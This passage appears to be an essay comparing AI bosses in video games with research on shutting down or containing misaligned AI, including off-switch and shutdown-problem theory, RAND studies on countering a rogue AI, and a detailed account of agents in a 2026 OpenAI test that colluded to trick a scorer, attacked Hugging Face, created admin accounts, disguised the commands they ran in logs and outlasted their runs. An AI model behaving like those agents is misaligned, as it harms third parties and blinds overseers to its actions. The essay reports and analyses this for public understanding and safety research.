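The station's AI, the WAU, has the job of keeping the people there alive, but nobody told it precisely what that meant. It grows machinery into dying bodies to keep them breathing. It also loads old brain scans into robots, some of which believe they are human and don't understand why they can't move. The WAU never threatens Simon or explains itself. By the usual definition it is misaligned, since its makers clearly didn't intend any of this, but it is still working on the task they gave it.

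Monsters the WAU has created wander the corridors, and Simon has no weapons, so the player has to hide or run. Late in the game, Simon reaches the WAU's heart, and a former station employee who is barely alive urges him to poison it. The player can do so by pushing Simon's arm into the heart, in which case Simon loses part of the arm, or can walk away. The heart doesn't fight back, and the story reaches the same ending either way.

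Choosing whether to kill the WAU is very different from fighting a boss. Killing it may also kill the last things on Earth that resemble people, but sparing it means it will go on making more creatures that suffer. No score or cutscene shows which decision was right, and players still argue about it.

The player can launch the ARK, a small computer holding the scanned minds of the station's crew in a pleasant simulated world. Simon copies himself into it just before the launch. One copy goes into space, while the one the player has been controlling stays in the dark at the bottom of the sea. The launch is a victory, but it feels awful. The player then controls the copy on the ARK for a few minutes.

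Critics admired the story but were much less keen on the monsters. Many players wanted to explore the station and think about it without being chased. Some installed a fan-made mod that stopped the creatures from attacking, and in 2017 Frictional added an official Safe Mode that did much the same. This is a small sign that players who care about the story don't always need an enemy, even in a horror game.

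### Losing the war and winning a battle

Horizon Zero Dawn puts humanity's defeat a thousand years in the past. The player controls Aloy, a hunter from a tribal society that lives among animal-shaped machines. She gradually learns what happened to the civilization before hers.

In Horizon Zero Dawn, a company in the 2060s sells armies of combat robots that can copy themselves and use living things for fuel. One group stops obeying orders and would consume the whole biosphere in little more than a year. The company built the robots without a back door so that no enemy could take them over, and breaking their encryption would take decades. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck gives up on saving anyone alive and designs GAIA, an AI that will finish cracking the codes after everyone is dead, switch off the robots and bring life back to the planet. Aloy's enemy is HADES, the part of GAIA meant to wipe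 out failed attempts to restore life.

Governments falsely told the public that Sobeck's project was a secret superweapon, and that ordinary citizens could save the world if they took up arms and held out until it was ready. Millions fought and died for a final battle that wasn't coming, and their resistance gave Sobeck the months she needed. Aloy hears this in recordings from the time. The writers took the usual promise of games like theirs, that enough bravery will beat the machines, and made it a lie told within the story.

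Horizon Zero Dawn does let Aloy defeat HADES. HADES tries to wake the old robots with a signal from a tower. Aloy fights her way there, defeats a huge war machine and disables HADES with a modified spear. The fight follows the game's normal rules, with weak points and retries. A scene after the credits shows that another character has captured HADES, so even this win isn't final.

Reviewers particularly praised the mystery of the old world, and the game had sold more than 20 million copies by late 2021. Players evidently don't mind a story in which humanity lost to its machines, as long as the defeat came before the game begins and they can do something about the present.

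The Canadian studio BioWare took a bigger risk in Mass Effect 3 (2012), the last part of a space trilogy, because the war in this game is still going on. The Reapers are a fleet of enormous machines that return every 50,000 years to harvest all advanced civilizations. Commander Shepard, the player's character, spends the game gathering allies, and a number shows their total strength. Shepard even kills a Reaper by aiming a targeting laser at its weak point while a fleet fires from orbit. But no fleet is large enough to win the war. The military's only hope is the Crucible, a device that earlier civilizations designed and nobody fully understands.

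At the end of Mass Effect 3, Shepard meets the AI that controls the Reapers. It explains that the Crucible can destroy the Reapers along with all other artificial intelligence, put Shepard in control of the Reapers, or merge organic and synthetic life. Each option stops the Reapers' harvest of advanced civilizations. Many fans found it hard to accept that the player beats the Reapers by choosing from options that the Reapers' own controller describes.

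In March 2012, furious fans complained that the endings of Mass Effect 3 looked nearly the same apart from the colour of the explosion, and that dozens of hours of decisions across three games had hardly counted. One campaign for a new ending raised about $80,000 for a children's charity to show that it was serious. The complaint was similar to the one about the System Shock remake, whose players found that the last fight ignored their preparation. It had little to do with whether the Reapers were beatable, since all three options defeat them or end the threat.

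That June, BioWare released a free Extended Cut, which explained the endings at greater length and added a fourth. Shepard can now reject all the options or shoot the AI's image. The AI answers "So be it" in the voice of a Reaper, and the allied fleets fight on and lose. Everybody the player has met in three games is presumably dead. Some fans thought this was the only ending true to Shepard, while others suspected BioWare of punishing them for complaining.

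The writers left some hope even in this ending. Shepard's friend Liara has buried records of the war and plans for the Crucible on several planets. Long afterwards, a recording of her plays for whoever has found them, and a last scene implies that these people learned enough from the records to survive when the Reapers came back.

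## Could a real misaligned AI be fought or switched off?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use. An agent is a copy of a language model that can operate a computer and work on a task for hours without further instructions. The attack lasted a few days before people cleaned up after it. One of the people who investigated it came away much more worried than before, although the outcome looks like evidence that humans can beat a misaligned AI. Games contain off-switches, weak points and final battles only because designers put them there, and earlier research on these features helps explain the case.

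### The Off-Switch Game

A machine could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it can't fetch coffee, or achieve almost any other goal, while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* and add that switching off an advanced AI might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. They then examine when a machine would leave its off switch alone.

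In their model, a robot is considering an action and a human can press its off-switch. The robot can go ahead at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot is about to buy its owner a non-refundable plane ticket. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants the trip, making the purchase worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner doesn't, making it worth −10. Buying without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the owner always judges correctly, asking first lets the good purchases through and stops the bad ones. That is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

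Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information about what it is trying to achieve.

People make mistakes, though. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, some good purchases fail and some bad ones go through, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. When *e* reaches 0.4, this falls to 2, the same as buying without asking. If the owner errs more often than that, the robot should buy the ticket without asking.

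The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot should ask only if the human makes mistakes less often than the robot would by going ahead. The paper assumes instead that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but reaches a similar conclusion. Its example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off-switch.

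That is reasonable with a toddler, but a superintelligence might think of all humans that way. It might be right about most decisions and still be wrong about the few that mattered. Making the robot less confident doesn't fully solve this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too little confidence asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

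The result also depends on the robot trying to do what is good for the human. A misaligned AI is by definition trying to do something else, so it would treat the human's decision as an obstacle. SHODAN, for example, knows the crew would oppose her plans. The Off-Switch Game is therefore useful to people designing a machine, but it offers little help to anyone facing one that has already gone wrong.

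### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studies whether engineers could build a machine that accepts shutdown whatever its other goals are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the three requirements of this shutdown problem: the machine must turn off safely when somebody uses the shutdown mechanism, must not block or trigger the mechanism, and must otherwise do its job well.

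It is easy to meet some of these requirements but hard to meet all of them. A machine that does nothing never interferes with the button, but it is useless. A machine that gets a large reward for being off will accept shutdown, but it may also misbehave to get somebody to press the button. Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to balance the rewards exactly. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

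Thornley proved in 2024 that this difficulty does not come only from badly designed rewards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his theorem, which concerns an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Thornley assumes the agent's preferences are consistent in fairly ordinary ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and adding an irrelevant option doesn't change its preferences. He also assumes it plans by reasoning backwards from the final outcome. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens after a press.

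Thornley proposes building an agent with no preference between a long life and a short one. Such an agent would prefer making ten paperclips to making five if it was going to shut down tonight in either case, and a thousand to five hundred if it was going to run for a year. But it would have no preference between making ten and shutting down tonight and making a thousand over a year. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to change when it shuts down. Whether engineers can train a powerful AI to adopt and keep such unusual preferences is an open question.

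*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether the theorem shows that shutting down advanced AI would be catastrophically difficult. An AI may prefer to stay on without being able to prevent its shutdown. A chess program plays to win, but it can't stop anybody from closing the laptop, because it can only make moves on the board. The theorem applies only to agents that can affect whether the shutdown button is pressed, and an agent with a slight preference for staying on might not do anything drastic to avoid shutdown.

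Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that some leading language models resisted shutdown in experiments when they had an unfinished task.

### Copies, chips and power stations

Most AI bosses are in one place, such as the ceiling of GLaDOS's chamber. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI would try to spread to any other servers it could reach.

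A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second could copy the model elsewhere in a little over two hours. If the company that owned it limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than nine days, and somebody would have a much better chance of noticing.

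A rogue AI that copied itself would have to rent or steal chips to run the copy, and a large model needs many expensive ones, along with electricity and cooling. Data centre owners tend to notice missing capacity and unpaid bills, so hardware is the nearest thing a real AI has to a weak point. But hospitals, banks and water supplies rely on the same hardware and power stations, so shutting them down could disrupt those services too.

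Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, looks at what governments could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He examines three extreme options that a country might, in principle, use quickly and alone:

- A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. It would damage the hospitals' computers too.
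- Shutting down the global internet would cut the copies off from one another. But the internet has no central switch, and many separate companies and governments would have to act together. Copies that were already running could carry on without a connection.
- Governments could release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. They would need to have a capable one ready, and to be sure that it would not cause the same trouble.

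Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that Vermeer found none of these reliable, because each has very uncertain effects, would do catastrophic damage and would be extremely hard to carry out. Players could hit MegaSmith until he exploded, but attacking a real AI in these ways would also damage systems that everyone else depends on.

Vermeer also worked on a second, more reassuring RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but thought it would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping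 without being noticed, and survive without human maintainers.

The last requirement is a real human advantage. An AI that killed everybody today would soon stop working, because nobody would be left to repair the power lines or make new chips. But an AI could wait until robots did that work. Companies are trying to build such robots for commercial reasons, so how long the advantage lasts depends partly on decisions that have nothing to do with AI safety.

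People would also have to find out what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American national security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the exercise's story, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. One of the main lessons was that it is important to establish who is behind an attack, since that would shape the international response. In a video game, the boss has a name and a health bar, but a government whose banks were failing might blame another government and retaliate.

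*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends preparing in advance, for example by designing systems to be secure from the start and building a strong safety culture at AI companies.

### Why there might be no battle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would lose to a superintelligence and probably wouldn't get a proper fight. They compare this to chess, where a beginner can't predict a much stronger opponent's moves but can predict who will win.

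An AI that planned to remove people as an obstacle would have no reason to announce itself, as Colossus does, or to send its robots out a few at a time. It would behave well until it was too strong to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which hides what it is doing, gets humans to work for it and spreads an engineered disease. They expect a real case to go differently, and Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence applies to Sable too. The general point doesn't depend on the story's details, but it does require the AI to be far more capable than the people trying to contain it.

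They also argue that there would be no second try. Engineers can test their methods on an AI that is too weak to do great harm, but the methods then have to work on one that is strong enough to do it. The weaker AI may behave well in tests because it can't yet get away with anything else. If the methods fail on the stronger one, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. On this view, humanity would not get the repeated attempts that players get against the card-game bot.

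Other people think humans would get many tries, because smaller failures would come first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview that AI systems would probably fail in ways that didn't threaten extinction before they failed in ways that did, and that people would presumably learn from the earlier failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) disagree with him in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They argue that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail, so it is wiser to prepare for the worst case than to wait for problems to appear. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, since small failures help only if people have time to act on them before a large one.

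In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system's power, meaning what it can change in the world, matters more than its intelligence, and that people can limit this power however intelligent the system is. They recommend familiar precautions, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. These could contain even a brilliant system, at least until somebody makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find a way past them or persuade somebody to let it out, as Ava does in *Ex Machina*.

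Humans can retry, an advantage that a game boss usually can't counter. They can run the same AI thousands of times, change its instructions, and look at everything it did. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) used this advantage to look for ways to keep a model safe to use even if it was hostile. It treated a strong model, GPT-4, as if it were trying to hide flaws in the programs it wrote. A weaker, trusted model picked out suspicious programs, and people checked a limited number of those. The method works only if the defenders can trust the records and the AI isn't too far ahead of the model checking it. Greenblatt later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, where agents had tampered with some of the records.

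### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents. Most of the activity that followed came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they cooperated to trick the automatic scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they realised this was outside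 their task and unethical, but joined in because it would help the others.

They were only trying to get a better mark, which is a good example of how a misaligned AI can do damage without a villain's plan for mankind.

The group's behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of the off-switch argument either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their tasks, and a few ended their runs early, because the results would be useful to the group. Others arranged for information to reach the group after they had stopped running. A plan shared by hundreds of agents can survive the shutdown of any one of them, so an agent doesn't have to protect itself for the plan to continue.

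OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. According to its August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff linked it to an earlier round of the same tests, in which agents were already exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded and taken control of an internal service, OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. The tests started again on 7 July, when incident responders did not yet understand how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

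Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intruders. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said in a talk in Helsinki in November, reported in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, that the security team saw a great many attempts at once. Some were clumsy, but no ordinary human attacker would have made so many in parallel.

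The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. As in Pragmata, people needed a machine's help against other machines.

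On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems, and the next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Identifying the attacker therefore took four days after the public announcement, even though the company that owned it was willing to help.

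By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Activity had dropped sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had reached the end of their runs. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, fixed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines.

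The shutdown at OpenAI took longer. On 20 July, staff stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 places where they had exchanged messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models and locked away the files. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. It took the company more than a week to be sure it had found all the models, even though they were on its own computers and nobody has suggested that they were hiding.

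### What each side makes of it

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases involved single agents editing a test in order to pass it, whereas in this one more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents.

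She thinks one more jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the best agents would probably be capable of it within six months. They could then interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, stronger models as the company built them. If the company handed more and more of its work to these models, the agents could end up controlling the company.

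Cotra is particularly worried about the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent reasoned about fooling people, but the same tricks would affect what people read. Cotra writes that if future agents were trying to deceive human investigators, there might not be such a clear warning before it was too late. This is the no-second-try argument again, except that Cotra thinks people have had a useful first try and may waste it.

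Several readers of her essay drew simpler conclusions. One asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other, and another recommended unplugging them. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish a task.

This is a strong argument. The agents were so conspicuous that the victim noticed them within days, they didn't resist being shut down, and the damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models that the public uses. So far, events fit Shah's prediction that smaller failures would come before large ones. But unplugging is harder than it sounds. OpenAI had designed the test environment to be isolated but made an exception so that the agents could install software, and useful agents usually need some connection to other systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment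 problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and suggested edits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Cotra can't rule out that agents succeeded in altering older records after 13 July.

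Early signs are mixed on whether people learn from small failures. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company admitted to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, and that the larger number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

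The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it will keep working with the state on safety standards.

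If the account is accurate, detection time fell from more than a week in July to a few minutes in September. But nothing triggered the off-switch automatically, and two hours is a long time for agents that had coordinated an attack over a weekend. OpenAI also had a working off-switch throughout July, but for most of the attack nobody there knew there was a reason to use it.

### When there is no enemy

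OpenAI could shut down the research model with little disruption because only a few of its staff used it. Deciding to switch off an AI that ran a country's payments or hospitals would be much harder, even if the switch worked perfectly.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them fairly content, and one that depends on soldiers is limited in what it can order them to do. If AI did most of the work, earned most of the revenue and provided security, these pressures would weaken, and governments could ignore their citizens with few consequences.

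Nobody has to plan this. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have, and a ministry hands decisions to an AI because it makes them faster and often better. Changes in one area encourage changes in another. For example, companies that make money from AI can pay for lobbying, and the resulting laws help them automate more. Every system might be obeying its owner the whole time. The off-switches would all work, but any company that used one would lose business to those that didn't.

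In Universal Paperclips, humans lose their influence by gradually trusting a single AI that plans to use that trust against them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no such AI, and so no traitor to expose and no moment when people could start to fight. That makes a very unsatisfying story, and Bostrom's good-story bias suggests that people will therefore underestimate how likely it is.

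This argument faces serious objections. It assumes that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all important work, including governing. People would also start with votes, property and laws on their side, and they could ask their own AI systems to warn them if they were losing influence. If those systems were honest and their owners listened, a slow loss of power would give people many more chances to correct it than a sudden attack would.

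Kulveit and colleagues answer that it isn't enough for each AI to be obedient, because competition can push everybody towards a result that nobody wants, and people who have lost influence are poorly placed to demand it back. They propose measuring how much economies, governments and cultures still depend on human participation, and limiting AI's role where that dependence falls too far. To do this, governments would have to give up some of the savings from automation before most voters had noticed a problem.

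## Does beating an AI boss teach people that AI can be beaten?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Two searches of a large archive of scientific preprints, one for games and one for films, found no study in which people defeated a fictional AI, or watched somebody defeat one, and then judged whether humans could beat a real one. Such a study may exist, since media researchers often publish elsewhere. For now, the case for an effect rests mostly on plausible mechanisms such as Bostrom's good-story bias.

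The nearest evidence, none of which involves a boss fight, comes from opinion polls and from research on television, killer robots and warnings about AI.

### Television and the belief that justice wins

The psychologist Markus Appel had a similar idea about television. Fictional plots usually end by restoring justice, so people who watch a lot of them may come to expect justice from the real world. Appel (2008) asked 128 Germans and 387 Austrians how much they watched each of 19 kinds of programme, whether the world is just and whether it is frightening. According to OnFiction (2008), a blog about the psychology of fiction, people who watched more television overall were more likely to find the world frightening, but people who watched more films, crime dramas, soap operas and other series were more likely to find it just.

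The complaint about AI bosses is also that people who see enough happy endings start to expect them. But Appel questioned people only once, so the link could run the other way, with people who believe in justice choosing stories in which the murderer goes to prison. The link may also be weak, because in a sample of 387 even a correlation of 0.1, which explains 1 per cent of the differences between people, is statistically significant.

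Eleven years later, Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations*, tested a more specific version on German adults. Crime drama is the television genre most like a boss fight, because an offender upsets the social order and the police usually catch him by the end. The researchers predicted that people who watched a lot of it would believe more strongly in a just world, but found no such link. Belief in a just world did correlate with a tendency to become absorbed in stories and with total viewing, which had correlated with fear in Appel's survey.

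This counts against the complaint about bosses, which assumes that people learn a particular lesson from a particular kind of victory. The crime drama survey was a fair test of whether television teaches people in that way. Games may work differently, because the player catches the villain.

Experiments give better evidence that fiction can change beliefs. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a story that contained true and false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on what readers believed, and the effect was even larger in a group that answered two weeks later. One possible reason is that people remember a claim longer than its source. Small experiments that find large effects often overestimate them, but this one shows that knowing a story is fiction doesn't fully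 protect readers from believing its false claims.

However, the false claims were about real-world topics, whereas a villain's defeat is an event in the plot. Readers who learn that a fictional detective solved a murder don't conclude that a real murder was solved. Players might instead absorb a game's background assumptions, such as that an AI is housed in one room (Portal) or that a space station has a self-destruct code (System Shock). Players who know that the designers arranged SHODAN's defeat could still assume that a real AI would have a central computer. If games mislead people, they may do it more through these assumptions than through the victory itself.

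A single film can also affect how people think about robots. In one psychology study, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of such robots than people who watched a different film. This clearer understanding was associated with more willingness to buy or use one, and the results held two weeks later. But seeing robots more clearly or favorably is very different from believing that humans could defeat them.

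### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment, published in 2018, to find out whether either side was right about the power of stories in which machines attack people. They describe the experiment in an article for Good Authority.

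They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, to remind them of killer robots. The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". With about 500 people in each half, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

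Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

Devoted fans opposed the weapons more than other people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if watching heroes destroy Terminators made people relaxed about armed machines. But this comparison has the same weakness as Appel's, because nobody assigned the fans to watch films, and they probably differ from other people in many ways. People can also oppose a weapon while thinking that humans could beat it.

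Dystopian stories usually show heroes fighting an oppressive government. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which such stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments gave no evidence for the common belief that dystopias make people trust politics less or feel politically powerless. Stories about a fight may therefore teach people that fighting is sometimes right, which is different from teaching them to expect to win.

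### What people expect of a dangerous AI

If games and films had made the public confident of beating a hostile AI, polls should show it, and they mostly don't. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo, 63 per cent thought it likely that humans would become unable to control AI, and 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*.

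Those answers came before the attack on Hugging Face, but people were still worried afterwards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried about people using AI to harm others. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

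These figures count strongly against the idea that AI bosses have lulled the public into feeling safe. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because there is no comparison group of Americans who grew up without Terminator and Portal. Such people might be even more worried, or might never have thought about the subject. People can also worry about AI without expecting to lose to it. Someone who expects humans to eventually win a terrible war with machines would still tell a pollster they were very concerned.

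Polls about an off-switch come closer to what games might teach, but they are hard to interpret. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful AI systems. Those voters may doubt that such a guarantee exists now, or may just think it sounds sensible. The question also asked whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement.

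A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a charity that campaigns on the risks of AI, tested people's knowledge of AI instead. Just under half of American adults correctly judged whether current AI can deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Video games aren't needed to explain the wrong answers, though, since most people have never read about the shutdown experiments.

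Some AI experts also assume that people can stop a dangerous AI, the belief that games are supposed to encourage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts that included the statement "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Experts who already worried about AI may have been more likely to read about oversight, so the reading may not have changed their minds. But unfamiliarity with the arguments seems a simpler explanation for trust in off-switches than having grown up defeating robots in games.

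One voter's remark suggests that people may remember the threat in a story better than the hero's victory. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in an Associated Press-NORC poll. He brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembered it, "the robots came back and killed everybody". He had forgotten that only one robot comes back in the film, and that a waitress crushes it in a factory press. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is only one man, but he had seen the hero win and still felt powerless over AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the complaint about beatable machines predicts.

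### Beliefs can change in an hour

People's views of AI are flexible enough that a game could change them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. They paid American adults with no background in computing to answer questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles, and analysed the responses of the 815 who passed a reading test. The human terms made little or no difference.

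A separate group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophe. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both measures rose slightly in the four groups that read neutral articles. The whole session took 38 minutes on average, and many players spend longer than that on one difficult boss.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants about losing control of AI. One statement, that people might become unable to switch off AI once it was advanced enough, was very close to the question about bosses. The result for this topic was inconclusive, partly because the researchers avoided repetition by using three statements before the reading and three different ones after it. The later statements were more extreme, so agreement fell in every group, including the group that had just read about catastrophe.

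It fell least in the warning group, by 0.14 points, compared with about 0.35 among people who read neutral articles about language models. The warnings may have made people more worried about losing control, but the evidence is weak because Hou and colleagues designed the study to test wording and had few people in the warning group.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a bigger change in a less representative group. Eighty-nine people answered the same survey before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Sixty per cent of those who knew little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs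 and none raised it.

The audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may answer differently a month later. Still, both studies suggest that explicit arguments can quickly change newcomers' views. A boss fight contains no argument, and GLaDOS, for example, never claims that real AI systems have detachable cores.

### How many players ever win

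Many people who buy a game with an AI boss never beat the boss. Online shops such as Steam publish the share of players who have earned each achievement, a badge for reaching a certain point in a game. Portal awards the Heartbreaker achievement for finishing the game, so the share of its Steam players who have earned it is a good estimate of the share who have beaten GLaDOS.

No one can calculate the share of all System Shock players who finished the game, because there is no public record of who finished the 1994 original and the remake's statistics cover only the remake. Pragmata came out in 2026, so the share of its players who have beaten IDUS will keep rising as slower players reach the end.

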